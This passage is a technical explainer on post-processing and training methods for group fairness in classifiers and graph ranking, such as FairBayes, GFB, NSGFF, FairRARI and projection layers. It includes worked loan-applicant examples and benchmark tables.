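
Further halving brings t down towards 0.05, where the decisions on A3 and B2 change. Each trial counts over all n people in the sample. Since the gap changes only when a threshold passes someone's score, about log n trials are enough, and the total running time is O(n log n), which grows only slightly faster than the sample. When Sakata and Fukuchi timed FairBayes on a dataset of about 200,000 face images, training took about 30 minutes and finding new thresholds took 0.05 seconds.

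The table also shows that eight people can't produce a gap of exactly 0.1. With many applicants and finely graded scores, almost nobody's score is exactly at a threshold, and the rule involves no randomness. If many people share the same score, as happens when all the features are categorical, the optimal rule approves some of the people at the threshold at random.

FairBayes meets the tolerance on its sample even if the model is poor, because step 4 counts actual approvals. Its accuracy guarantee is weaker because it depends on how close the model's scores are to the true probabilities. If the scores are inaccurate, thresholding them can be far from optimal.

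### Equalized odds and randomised decisions

Demographic parity constrains only each group's selection rate, so separate thresholds for each group can always satisfy it, except when tied scores prevent an exact match. Equalized odds constrains both the true and false positive rates, and *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) points out that moving a threshold to correct one error rate also changes the other.

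Hardt and colleagues solve this with randomised decisions. Their construction works even if a vendor gives the bank only decisions and no scores. The bank then chooses four probabilities of final approval, one for each combination of group and original decision. The expected error and all the rates are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program finds the best choice.

The original decisions on the eight applicants give true and false positive rates of 1 and 0.5 in group A, and 0.5 and 0 in group B. The best solution keeps each approval in group A with probability 2/3 and leaves refusals unchanged. In group B, it keeps all approvals and changes each refusal to an approval with probability 1/3. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 2/3 and a false positive rate of 1/3. The expected error rate rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

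Scores give the bank more options because it can choose a threshold for each group. As it lowers a group's threshold from 1 to 0, the group's false positive rate and true positive rate trace the ROC curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the bank approves nobody, to (1, 1), where it approves everybody. A fixed threshold for each group satisfies equalized odds only if both thresholds give the same point, where the two groups' curves meet. The curves may meet only at the ends, or at a point where the bank makes many mistakes.

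By randomising between two thresholds, a bank can also reach points below a group's ROC curve. Suppose the best the bank can do for group B is to approve 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. The model predicts better for group A, where a strict threshold approves 40% of repayers and no defaulters, and a lenient one approves 90% of repayers and 50% of defaulters. If the bank applies the strict threshold with probability 0.6 and the lenient one with probability 0.4, it approves 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 90% = 60% of group A's repayers and 0.4 × 50% = 20% of its defaulters, the same as in group B. Group A applicants who score between the two thresholds get a loan with probability 0.4.

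The accuracy of the result depends on the group that the model predicts worst, because the bank has to give up its better predictions for the other group. Hardt and colleagues see this as a useful incentive to collect better data on every group. However, the bank also deliberately makes worse decisions about group A without making better ones about group B. Equal opportunity avoids the lottery because it only requires equal true positive rates, which two fixed thresholds can always achieve if the ROC curves are continuous.

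### More than two classes

Suppose the bank predicts one of three outcomes: an applicant repays on time, repays late or defaults. Demographic parity now requires the groups to have the same rate of each prediction. If the bank sets a higher bar for "on time" in group A, the applicants who miss it move to "late" or "default", which changes those rates too, so no single t controls all three.

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) derives the optimal rule for any number of classes and groups. The rule is an optimal transport, a way of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. It moves each group's distribution of class probabilities onto a distribution of predicted classes that is the same for all groups, or nearly the same if there is a tolerance.

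Each group gets one offset per class. The bank adds the offsets to an applicant's class probabilities and predicts the class with the largest total. With three classes, the possible probabilities form a triangle, and a group's offsets divide it into three regions along a Y-shaped boundary. Five groups and five classes need 25 offsets, but only 20 matter, because adding the same amount to all of a group's offsets doesn't change the prediction. The offsets depend on one another, so Xian and colleagues use a linear program to find the shared rates and the reassignments that add the least error together, then extract the offsets from the solution. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) shows that, with two classes, its multi-class rule reduces to a shifted threshold on one probability.

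More offsets also require more data. When Xian and colleagues predicted five income brackets for five racial categories, a gap remained even at the strictest settings. They suspect the smaller groups had too few examples.

### Training features for later thresholding

FairBayes trains the model without accounting for the later shift in thresholds. Sakata and Fukuchi propose a training method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), that prepares the features for this shift. The bank still trains once and chooses δ afterwards, using the same search for t.

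The method starts from a formula for how accuracy recovers when the bank loosens the tolerance from zero to δ:

accuracy at δ = accuracy at zero + E[ |2η − 1| × 1(η lies between the two thresholds) ]

Here the two thresholds are those for the applicant's group at tolerances zero and δ, and 1(…) equals 1 for people between them, whose decisions change, and 0 for everyone else. Say group A's threshold is 0.6 at tolerance zero and 0.55 at δ. An applicant with η = 0.58 goes from refused to approved, and the bank's chance of being right rises from 0.42 to 0.58, a gain of 0.16. An applicant with η = 0.52 is still refused, so there is no gain. Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that training should move people between 0.5 and the strictest threshold towards that threshold, where a small relaxation recovers the most accuracy.

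The formula doesn't prove that this improves accuracy at every tolerance, because the first term also depends on the features. If new features move an applicant from 0.52 to 0.58 and the thresholds don't change, the bank's chance of being right rises from 0.48 to 0.58 at δ but falls from 0.48 to 0.42 at tolerance zero. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the whole trade-off curve improves.

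GFB encourages the concentration with a distance loss. For a logit z and the strictest threshold τ, also written as a logit, the loss is |τ − z| if z lies between 0 and τ, and zero otherwise. With τ = 0.41, a logit of 0.10 adds 0.31 to the loss, while logits of 1.0 and −0.5 add nothing. The layers that produce the features minimise

(1 − λ) × distance loss + λ × prediction loss

The training loss still contains a weight λ, for which the paper reports no value. Its role differs from that of the penalty weight in the previous section because the tolerance δ sets the allowed gap after training. A badly chosen λ can therefore needlessly reduce accuracy, but it can't loosen the fairness condition. The developer still has to choose λ and would discover a poor choice only after a full training run.

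The last layers, which turn features into logits, are trained only to minimise the prediction loss. If they were also trained on the distance loss, they could reduce it by moving the logits towards τ without regard to who repays. This makes training a two-level problem, in which the feature layers are trained on the assumption that the last layers are already optimal. Sakata and Fukuchi solve it approximately with an existing algorithm that updates both levels at every step. Its convergence proof assumes a strongly convex prediction loss, which they acknowledge neural networks generally don't have.

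There is one more complication. The threshold τ depends on t, and t depends on everyone's logits, so a change to one logit moves the target for all of them. The gradient has to include this effect, so Sakata and Fukuchi replace the counts in the search for t with a smooth, increasing stand-in such as a sigmoid. The smoothed gap φ then falls strictly as t rises, so exactly one t makes it zero, and the implicit function theorem gives the slope:

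∂t/∂zᵢ = −(∂φ/∂zᵢ) / (∂φ/∂t)

If raising one logit by 0.01 widens the gap by 0.001, and raising t by 0.01 narrows it by 0.02, then t must rise by 0.0005 to keep the gap at zero. GFB thus sends gradients through the threshold calculation, but its prediction loss still compares outcomes with the uncorrected scores, so it falls between post-processing and training through the layer.

### Results on four datasets

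Sakata and Fukuchi tested GFB on two sets of face images and two tables of personal data. The tasks were to predict whether a face in CelebA is labeled "attractive", whether a person in UTKFace is at least 30, whether someone in Adult earns over $50,000, and whether a defendant in COMPAS reoffends within two years. They defined groups by gender in the first three datasets and by race, Caucasian or not, in COMPAS.

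They compared GFB with FairBayes and three methods that use penalties or competing objectives in training. YOTO is the single network that takes λ as an input. EPO (Exact Pareto Optimal search) trains a separate model for each chosen balance between prediction loss and unfairness. FairBiNN trains some layers for accuracy and others for fairness, and also needs a new model for each balance. They tested each method at ten settings and averaged the results over five runs.

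The main measure is hypervolume, the area that a method's best combinations of accuracy and gap cover, measured from a corner with low accuracy and a large gap. The values are rescaled for each dataset, so a difference of 0.05 doesn't mean five percentage points of accuracy. Higher is better:

| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
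| UTKFace | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 |

GFB scored higher than FairBayes and YOTO on all four datasets. FairBiNN scored higher than GFB consistently across runs on UTKFace, and also on COMPAS, though the runs there were mixed. EPO also scored slightly higher than GFB on COMPAS. GFB's improvement over FairBayes is clearest on CelebA. On COMPAS the average improvement was 0.057 but the median was 0.002, so a few runs account for most of it.

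The second measure, inverted hypervolume, looks at a method's wasted settings, those that another of its settings beats on both accuracy and fairness or beats on one and ties on the other. It measures the area from the ideal corner to these points, so lower is better:

| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.456 | 0.383 | 0.322 | 0.262 | 0.227 |
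| UTKFace | 0.444 | 0.258 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.101 |
| Adult | 0.480 | 0.351 | 0.431 | 0.253 | 0.251 |
| COMPAS | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.366 | 0.172 | 0.140 |

GFB has the lowest average on every dataset, though its lead over FairBayes on Adult is negligible, and FairBayes scored lower in some runs there. The measure probably favours these two methods, which only adjust the thresholds of one trained model. EPO and FairBiNN train separately for each setting, so an unlucky run can leave one setting worse than its neighbour.

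All the methods in the comparison, including FairBayes, were trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well. Unless its focusing parameter is zero, focal loss doesn't generally produce true probabilities. The search for t can still meet the tolerance, but when the groups differ in size, the formula may no longer pick the pair of thresholds that loses the least accuracy.

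On CelebA, GFB took about 50 minutes to train, compared with 30 for FairBayes. FairBiNN took about 37 minutes per setting, or more than six hours for all ten. A bank whose tolerance is known and fixed needs only one of those settings, and on UTKFace or COMPAS it might reasonably prefer FairBiNN. GFB also handles only two groups and two classes, and it doesn't cover equalized odds.

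## Rescaling group scores in the output activation

A bank uses a threshold to turn scores into decisions, but some systems only output scores. For example, a social network that recommends people for a running club scores all its users and lists the highest first. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos want mean-score parity, which means that the average score is the same in both groups of users. They first add this condition to the training loss with a weight. Then they replace the weight with an output activation that multiplies each group's scores by a constant.

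### Scores that spread through a graph

A graph consists of nodes, such as people, and edges, such as friendships. A graph filter starts with a value for each node, its prior, and spreads these values along the edges to give each node a score, its posterior. To find likely members of the running club, the site gives known members a prior of 1 and everyone else a prior of 0. People with many short connections to known members then get high scores. The filter has no parameters to train.

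Personalised PageRank, the best-known filter, repeatedly sets each node's score to a times what arrives from its neighbours plus (1 − a) times its own prior, where a is usually 0.85. Heat kernels, another family, give a value that has travelled n steps the weight e^(−t) × tⁿ/n!. With t = 1, the weights are 37% for a node's own prior, 37% for values from one step away, and 18% for values from two steps away.

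Either kind of filter can favour one group. If all the known members are men and men mostly befriend men, little of the score reaches women. Even with balanced priors, people with more friends tend to score higher, so a group whose members have fewer friends gets lower scores on average.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos set their target through a condition called φ-fairness, under which the protected group receives a fixed share φ of the total score:

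sum of protected scores = φ × sum of all scores

If φ equals the protected group's share of the nodes, the two groups have equal means and the prule is 1. Lower prule targets correspond to other values of φ. For example, when half of the nodes are protected, a prule of 0.8 requires φ = 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44.

### The loss with a weight

One way to reach the target is to change the priors without changing the filter. *Applying Fairness Constraints on Graph Node Ranks under Personalization Bias* (Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris) does this with a formula that has a few adjustable parameters, and *Prior Signal Editing* (Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea further. The 2023 system, neural surrogate graph filter fairness (NSGFF), instead uses a small neural network that takes each node's original prior, original score and protected status and outputs a new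 prior. The same filter then spreads the new priors.

The original loss for training this network is

utility loss + λ × (1 − prule)

The utility loss is the average relative change in the scores, |1 − new score/old score|. It uses relative change because absolute change would barely reflect harm to low-scoring nodes, many of which are protected. For example, a drop of 0.05 reduces a score of 0.5 by 10% but reduces a score of 0.05 to zero.

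Searching for λ is especially awkward here because the developer trains the network afresh for every graph and every set of priors, so each new query could need its own search. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos explain that the best λ is the smallest one that reaches the fairness target. With a larger λ, fairness can dominate training and move the scores further from the originals than necessary.

### The rescaling function

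To avoid the search, they set λ to zero and guarantee the shares in the output activation. If r is a node's raw output, the activation returns

protected node: φ × r / (sum of r over protected nodes)

unprotected node: (1 − φ) × r / (sum of r over unprotected nodes)

This version corrects two errors in the printed formula. The printed denominator for unprotected nodes multiplies each score by an indicator that is zero for those nodes, so the formula divides by zero. The formula also gives the share 1 − φ to the protected group, which contradicts the paper's definition of φ-fairness. Swapping the shares makes no difference when the groups are the same size. But in Citeseer, a network of scientific publications that the paper uses for testing, 701 of the 3,327 nodes are protected. The printed shares would give them 79% of the total score and an average score 14 times that of the other nodes.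 The reported results have a prule of 1.000, so the software presumably uses the correct formula.

Here is the corrected function on four nodes, with φ = 0.5:

| Node | Group | Score before | Multiplier | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unprotected | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | unprotected | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | protected | 0.15 | 2.5 | 0.375 |
| 4 | protected | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.125 |

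Before rescaling, the unprotected nodes had 0.8 of the total score and the protected nodes had 0.2, so the prule was 0.25. After rescaling, each group has 0.5. Node 1 still ranks above node 2, and node 3 above node 4, because every node in a group has the same multiplier. The order across groups has changed, and node 3 has moved from third place to first.

Whether the new order is better depends on which nodes are relevant. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant node scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Suppose nodes 1 and 3 are the real members of the club. Before rescaling, three of the four pairs of a member and a non-member are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. After rescaling, all four are, and the AUC is 1. If nodes 1 and 2 are the members instead, the same rescaling lowers the AUC from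 1 to 0.5. Rescaling helps only when the original scores understated the protected group's relevance.

The function needs non-negative raw outputs with a positive total in each group. If no score reaches the protected nodes, scaling cannot raise their total. The function also suits scores without a fixed scale better than probabilities, since scaling can push a probability above 1 (0.5 multiplied by 2.5 is 1.25). Krasanakis and Papadopoulos note that it extends to more than two groups if each group's scores are divided by their sum, though they test only two.

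Plain rescaling doesn't require a neural network, because a developer can apply it to the finished scores of any filter. The *Postprocessors* documentation for pygrank, a software library for ranking nodes, lists an option of this kind.

### Training through the rescaling

In NSGFF the rescaling stays in place during training, so the loss compares the rescaled scores with the original ones. If the network changes the priors so that both protected nodes' raw outputs double, the sum the activation divides by also doubles, and the final scores stay the same. But if only node 4's raw output rises, from 0.05 to 0.10, the final scores become 0.30 for node 3 and 0.20 for node 4. Since each group's total is already fixed, the gradient carries no information about it, and training can only change how that total is divided among the group's members.

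Dividing each group's share differently among its nodes can reduce the utility loss. Plain rescaling lowers the unprotected scores by 37.5% and raises the protected scores by 150%, for a utility loss of 0.94. The lowest possible loss under parity is 0.65, with scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.05. This solution changes only the highest score in each group, where a change of a given size is smallest relative to the original score. But it puts node 2 ahead of node 1, so a lower utility loss can come with a worse ranking.

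Krasanakis and Papadopoulos similarly object that adjusting scores directly, without regard to the graph, can destroy the order within a group. Their network can only change the priors, and the filter then spreads each change to neighbouring nodes, which makes it harder to alter one node's score in isolation.

Before the rescaling, the activation applies one more function to keep training stable:

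r₀ × (δ + r) / (δ + r₀)

Here r₀ is the node's original score and δ is a positive setting. The function returns r₀ if the network hasn't changed the score. Otherwise it damps the change, most strongly for nodes with low original scores. With δ = 0.05, if the network raises node 4's score from 0.05 to 0.10, the function returns 0.075, which halves the increase. For node 1, an increase of 0.05 becomes 0.045. Without this damping, the relative errors of low-scoring nodes could dominate training.

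### Results on 48 tasks

The experiments cover five graphs and two kinds of task. In the recommendation tasks, the priors are 10%, 30% or 50% of a community's known members, and AUC measures how well the scores rank the remaining members above other nodes. In the diffusion tasks, the priors are random numbers assigned to a fraction of the nodes, and the experiments measure how closely the fair scores follow the original ones. The protected attributes include gender in two social networks and political opinion in networks of blogs and books. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos ran 48 tasks with each of eight filters, and always aimed for a prule of 1.

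The eight filters combine two settings each of PageRank and heat kernels with two ways of passing scores along an edge. In column normalisation, a node divides its score equally among its neighbours. Symmetric normalisation divides by the square root of the product of the two nodes' numbers of neighbours. The table compares NSGFF with plain rescaling of the finished scores. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for utility loss:

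| Filter | AUC, uncorrected | AUC, rescaled afterwards | AUC, NSGFF | Utility loss, rescaled afterwards | Utility loss, NSGFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank 0.85, column | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.752 | 0.041 | 0.084 |
| PageRank 0.90, column | 0.756 | 0.740 | 0.751 | 0.038 | 0.073 |
| Heat kernel 1, column | 0.765 | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.047 | 0.173 |
| Heat kernel 3, column | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.762 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
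| PageRank 0.85, symmetric | 0.774 | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| PageRank 0.90, symmetric | 0.773 | 0.749 | 0.763 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Heat kernel 1, symmetric | 0.774 | 0.753 | 0.766 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Heat kernel 3, symmetric | 0.774 | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.037 | 0.027 |

Both methods reached a prule of 1.000 throughout. On the recommendation tasks, where the uncorrected prule was between 0.45 and 0.63, plain rescaling lowered AUC by 0.019 on average, while NSGFF lowered it by only 0.006. Training through the activation recovered about two thirds of the lost AUC.

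The other baselines had lower AUCs than NSGFF. LFPRP, which redistributes scores between groups at every step of the filter, works only for column-normalised PageRank and had AUCs of 0.744 and 0.742. LFPRO, which moves scores gradually between groups after filtering, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74, and its prule on these tasks never exceeded 0.89. The earlier prior-editing formula did about as well as plain rescaling.

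On the diffusion tasks, plain rescaling beat NSGFF for all four column-normalised filters, with about a quarter to a half of the utility loss. The random priors were already nearly fair, with a prule of about 0.9, so small multipliers were enough. NSGFF should still have done at least as well, because its activation would produce exactly the scores of plain rescaling if its network returned the original priors unchanged, and training minimises the same utility loss that the experiment measures. Its higher loss therefore means that training missed a better available solution. One probable reason is that the theory behind NSGFF requires symmetric normalisation, so the method handles column normalisation by training a symmetric substitute and converting its scores.

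A developer can guard against such failures by computing both sets of scores and keeping the set with the lower utility loss. This comparison needs no labelled data. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos recommend this kind of check when it is unclear whether their method applies.

A smaller experiment on Citeseer tests harder cases by spreading priors from a single community, which gives a prule between 0.04 and 0.15 before correction. With PageRank at 0.85 and random priors, plain rescaling had a utility loss of 0.69. A network that adjusted the scores directly, with the same activation but no filter, had a loss of 0.62, and the full system had a loss of 0.36. Most of the improvement in this case came from editing the priors and filtering them again, and training through the activation contributed little by itself.

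The experiments show that the activation achieves exact parity with a modest loss in performance, but they don't compare it with a network trained with a tuned λ. The argument for removing λ is based on the effort of searching for a good value.

### The optimization horizon radius

Training starts near the original scores and may not reach the best fair scores if they are far away. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos derive a distance within which, according to their theory, it can reach them. They call it the optimization horizon radius. For n nodes it is

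0.5 × n × (smallest eigenvalue / largest eigenvalue) × (smallest multiplier / largest multiplier)

The filter's eigenvalues show how strongly it passes on different patterns of change. If the smallest is close to zero, the filter almost erases some edits to the priors, so those edits can't do much to correct the scores. For PageRank with a = 0.85, the ratio of the smallest eigenvalue to the largest is at least 0.15/1.85, or about 0.08. For a heat kernel with t = 3, the lower bound is only 0.0025.

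The multipliers are those of the output activation. In the four-node example they are 0.625 and 2.5, so their ratio is 0.25, which is also the original prule. With a target of equal means, this is always so, because each group's multiplier is inversely proportional to its mean. A group whose average is a quarter of the other's needs a multiplier four times as large. The radius therefore shrinks in proportion to the original prule, and scores that were very unfair to begin with have the weakest guarantee. (The match is only approximate during training, since the multipliers depend on the network's current raw outputs.)

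The measured results don't show a collapse at low prules. In the hardest Citeseer case, with an original prule of 0.039, NSGFF had a utility loss of 0.65. This was its highest loss in that experiment, but plain rescaling had a loss of 2.48.

The size of the radius is also doubtful. The factor n comes from an extra penalty on the total score, whose gradient is a vector of n ones and minus ones. The proof takes the length of this vector to be n, but the radius is meant to be a Euclidean distance, and the vector's Euclidean length is √n. For Citeseer, that length is 58 instead of 3,327. The penalty seems to matter little in practice, since Krasanakis and Papadopoulos got nearly identical results without it.

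### The search and running time that remain

NSGFF still has settings to tune. For every new task, the software tries networks with three to nine layers and three values of δ, which makes 21 combinations. It trains each one for at most 50 passes and then trains the best one fully. Trying five values of λ as well would have raised the total to 105. As with the weight in GFB, a poor choice can't break the fairness condition.

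The whole procedure typically runs the filter thousands of times. On Citeseer it took several minutes, whereas one run of the filter took less than 20 milliseconds. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos consider the procedure unsuitable for graphs with millions of nodes and suggest plain rescaling or LFPRP instead.

The more recent *FairRARI* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) achieves exact group shares for PageRank without training a network. After every step of the PageRank calculation, it replaces the scores with the nearest scores that have the required group shares. This is a projection, which the next section covers. The method handles any number of groups and adds at most 10% to PageRank's running time. The paper doesn't compare it with NSGFF.

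Projecting only the finished scores can reduce many of a group's scores to zero. The FairRARI paper shows this with an experiment on a network of political books that raised one group's share of the total from 0.47 to 0.90. The projection subtracted the same amount from every score in the other group, stopping at zero, which left about 75% of that group with a score of zero. Rescaling would have multiplied the other group's scores by 0.10/0.53, or about 0.19, so every positive score would have stayed positive. FairRARI's solution also left none of them at zero.

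*Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (Wang, Zhou and Gionis, 2026) instead changes how much score passes along each edge, to minimise the squared difference between the groups' shares and their targets. A site could act on the new weights, for instance by showing users more posts from some of their friends. But some targets can't be reached, whatever the edge weights are. If 15% of each node's score comes from a uniform prior, a group with half of the nodes always receives between 7.5% and 92.5% of the total.

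### Equal means and equal distributions

Two groups can have the same mean score and still have different score distributions, as with the bank's eight loan applicants. In the four-node example, a cut-off of 0.35 after rescaling would select one of the two protected nodes and neither of the unprotected ones.

*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in each group, so the groups have equal positive rates at every threshold. The paper measures violations with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest gap in those rates over all thresholds. The KS distance for the eight applicants is 0.5.

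To make the distributions equal, the method replaces each prediction with its rank within the group, then converts the rank back to a score with a function that all groups share. The fair prediction is Q(F(f(x))), where f(x) is the original prediction, F gives the share of the person's group with predictions no higher than f(x), and Q is the shared function. Ranks have the same distribution in every group, so any Q makes the score distributions equal, and the developer can choose the Q that predicts best.

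At each rank, Q has to give one score to people from both groups. If their true probabilities are 0.70 and 0.90 and the groups are equally large, the score with the lowest expected cross-entropy is the average, 0.80. In general it is the average of the groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size, and the same holds for squared error. Here is the result for the eight applicants, if their scores are true probabilities:

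| Rank in group | Score in A | Score in B | Common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the bank now approves A1, A2, B1 and B2, the same people it approved with the best group-specific thresholds in the previous section. At tolerance zero, the optimal thresholds lie on opposite sides of 1/2, at distances inversely proportional to group size, so their average weighted by group size is always 1/2. Applicants at those thresholds have the same rank in their groups, so their common score is also 1/2. Matching quantiles therefore gives the most accurate decisions under exact demographic parity, and it equalises approval rates at any other threshold the bank might adopt.

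In practice, Feng and colleagues fit an ordinary model for each group and convert its predictions to ranks. They then pool the groups and fit Q as a non-decreasing function that predicts the outcome from the rank. This second fit minimises the loss of the final, fair predictions without changing the group models. This fit also works for losses without a simple formula for Q, such as absolute error, where the best common score is the median of a mixture of the groups' outcomes.

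The procedure has no penalty weight, but a smooth Q requires choosing other settings. Feng and colleagues searched over up to 110 of them by cross-validation. Using a step function for Q avoids that search. The finished model stores each group's distribution from the training data, so it can score one applicant at a time. Its guarantee for new applicants has the same limit as that of group-specific thresholds.

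Feng and colleagues tested the method on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, divided into four groups by predominant race. Over 100 random splits of the data, it kept the KS distance low and predicted chosen quantiles of the crime rate more accurately than an earlier fair method, which uses the fair predictions closest to an unfair model's. In a simulation with outliers, the fair model's loss rose further above the unconstrained model's when they increased the shift in outcome due to group membership from 1 to 5.

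## Projecting predictions onto a fairness constraint

Rescaling suits scores that can't be negative, but a classifier's logits often are. If one group's mean logit is 1 and the other's is −0.5, no positive multipliers make the two means equal. Troxell and colleagues avoid this problem with a "fairness layer", which replaces a batch of raw outputs with the nearest batch that meets a chosen fairness condition. A bank can attach the layer to the end of any network and train with it in place.

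### The nearest permitted batch

If z₁, …, zₙ are the raw outputs for n applicants, the layer returns the predictions p₁, …, pₙ that minimise

(p₁ − z₁)² + … + (pₙ − zₙ)²

among all those that meet the condition. The condition has to be linear, so it can only limit weighted sums of the predictions. Troxell and colleagues use it for mean-score parity, for equal average errors in each group, and for the averaged version of equalized odds. They can't use it for approval rates, because a count of approvals is not a weighted sum of scores.

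With two groups and a limit ε on the gap between their means, the answer is a short formula. Suppose group 0 has n₀ members, group 1 has n₁, and group 0's mean raw output is higher by G, which is more than ε. Squared distance makes one large change more expensive than several small ones with the same total, so the cheapest way to move a group's mean is to shift all its members equally. Let group 0 fall by a and group 1 rise by b. The layer minimises n₀a² + n₁b² while keeping a + b = G − ε. At the minimum n₀a = n₁b, which gives

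a = (n₁/n) × (G − ε)

b = (n₀/n) × (G − ε)

If the gap is already within ε, the predictions don't change. Otherwise, predictions for a group with 20% of the applicants move four times as far as those for the other group, just as the smaller group's threshold did under the optimal threshold rule. When ε is zero, each person's prediction shifts by the overall mean minus their group's mean. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) shows that this formula holds for any number of groups.

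The layer needs a numerical solver when there are several overlapping attributes or when each prediction has upper and lower bounds. A layer like this, which outputs the solution to an optimization problem, is called a differentiable optimization layer.

### Equal means and unequal approval rates

Suppose the layer processes six applicants with ε = 0. The two groups' mean logits start at 1 and −0.5, so the gap G is 1.5 and the layer shifts each group's logits by 0.75 toward the other group. The bank approves anyone with a logit above zero.

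| Group | Raw logit | Shift | New logit | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.75 | 1.25 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | no | no |
| 1 | 3 | +0.75 | 3.75 | yes | yes |
| 1 | −2 | +0.75 | −1.25 | no | no |
| 1 | −2.5 | +0.75 | −1.75 | no | no |

Both groups now have a mean logit of 0.25, but the bank still approves two thirds of group 0 and one third of group 1. The mean probabilities after a sigmoid also differ, at 0.55 and 0.45, although that gap of 0.10 is much smaller than the original 0.32.

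The shift can go the wrong way. Among the eight applicants from the earlier sections, the bank approved more people in group A, but group B had the higher mean logit, so the layer would raise every logit in group A by about 0.10 and lower every logit in group B by the same amount.

Kariotakis and Konar prove an upper bound on the gap between the groups' mean probabilities. The bound is the sum of a term for the difference between the group means and a term for the spread within each group, and equalising the means removes only the first. For the six applicants, the remaining term is 0.82, far above the actual gap of 0.10.

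On real data, equal means often do bring approval rates closer. FairProp is a graph neural network, which repeatedly mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. It applies the group shift to the features after every mixing step. Kariotakis and Konar compared it with the same network without the shift, and measured the gap in positive decisions. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

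| Dataset | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, equal means | Gap, no constraint | Gap, equal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9 | 80.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Recidivism | 67.1 | 66.8 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7 | 67.3 | 6.6 | 0.2 |

The gaps shrank a great deal and accuracy barely fell, although a gap of 3.5 points remained on Recidivism. Predictions worsened more in a regression test on the GermanCredit dataset, where the average error rose from 0.404 to 0.481.

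Troxell and colleagues distribute their layer as a software package, fairness_training. Its feature list calls the mean-score condition "demographic parity", but its *Core Concepts* page advises developers to consider other methods if they need a condition to hold for yes/no decisions.

### Gradients through the layer

Training through the layer requires its derivatives, but a solver gives no formula to differentiate. Its solution does satisfy a known set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and differentiating these shows how the solution changes with the raw outputs. This means solving one system of linear equations per training step. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) use the same principle in *Πnet*, a projection layer for general convex constraints. They explain that differentiating through every iteration of the solver instead can take prohibitive amounts of memory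 and computation.

For the group shift, the backward calculation is the same as the forward one. The layer takes the slope of the loss for each prediction, subtracts the group's mean slope and adds the overall mean slope. Suppose the first two applicants in group 0 and the first in group 1 repay. With cross-entropy, the slope for each prediction is the score minus the outcome, where repayment counts as 1:

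| Group | Raw logit | Score after the layer | Repays | Slope at the prediction | Slope at the raw output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.78 | yes | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.56 | yes | −0.44 | −0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | no | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.98 | yes | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.22 | no | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0.15 | no | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Training raises an output when its slope is negative and lowers it when its slope is positive. At the predictions, the slopes average −0.11 in group 0 and 0.12 in group 1, so without the layer's correction an update would tend to move the groups apart. After the correction, both averages are about zero at the raw outputs, so the gradient no longer separates the groups, though training can still reorder people within each group.

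Troxell and colleagues prove more generally that when a constraint is binding, the layer removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to it and leaves the rest unchanged. They also prove that the layer never increases the distance between two batches of predictions, so it can't make gradients explode. The layer is differentiable except where a constraint starts or stops binding, and training has essentially no chance of landing exactly on such a point.

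Once the gap in the raw outputs exceeds the tolerance, the layer removes any part of the gradient that would widen the gap, but also any part that would narrow it. The loss then does nothing to reduce the gap. The raw outputs may therefore be less fair than those of an ordinary network, so the bank can't train with the layer and then leave it out.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, object that this kind of deletion can impair training. A projection sends many different raw outputs to the same point, so the network gets no signal about the differences between them. They instead pull every output smoothly towards a fixed point inside the permitted set, which keeps different outputs distinct. However, the resulting predictions can approach the edge of the set but never reach it, and the best fair predictions often lie on the edge.

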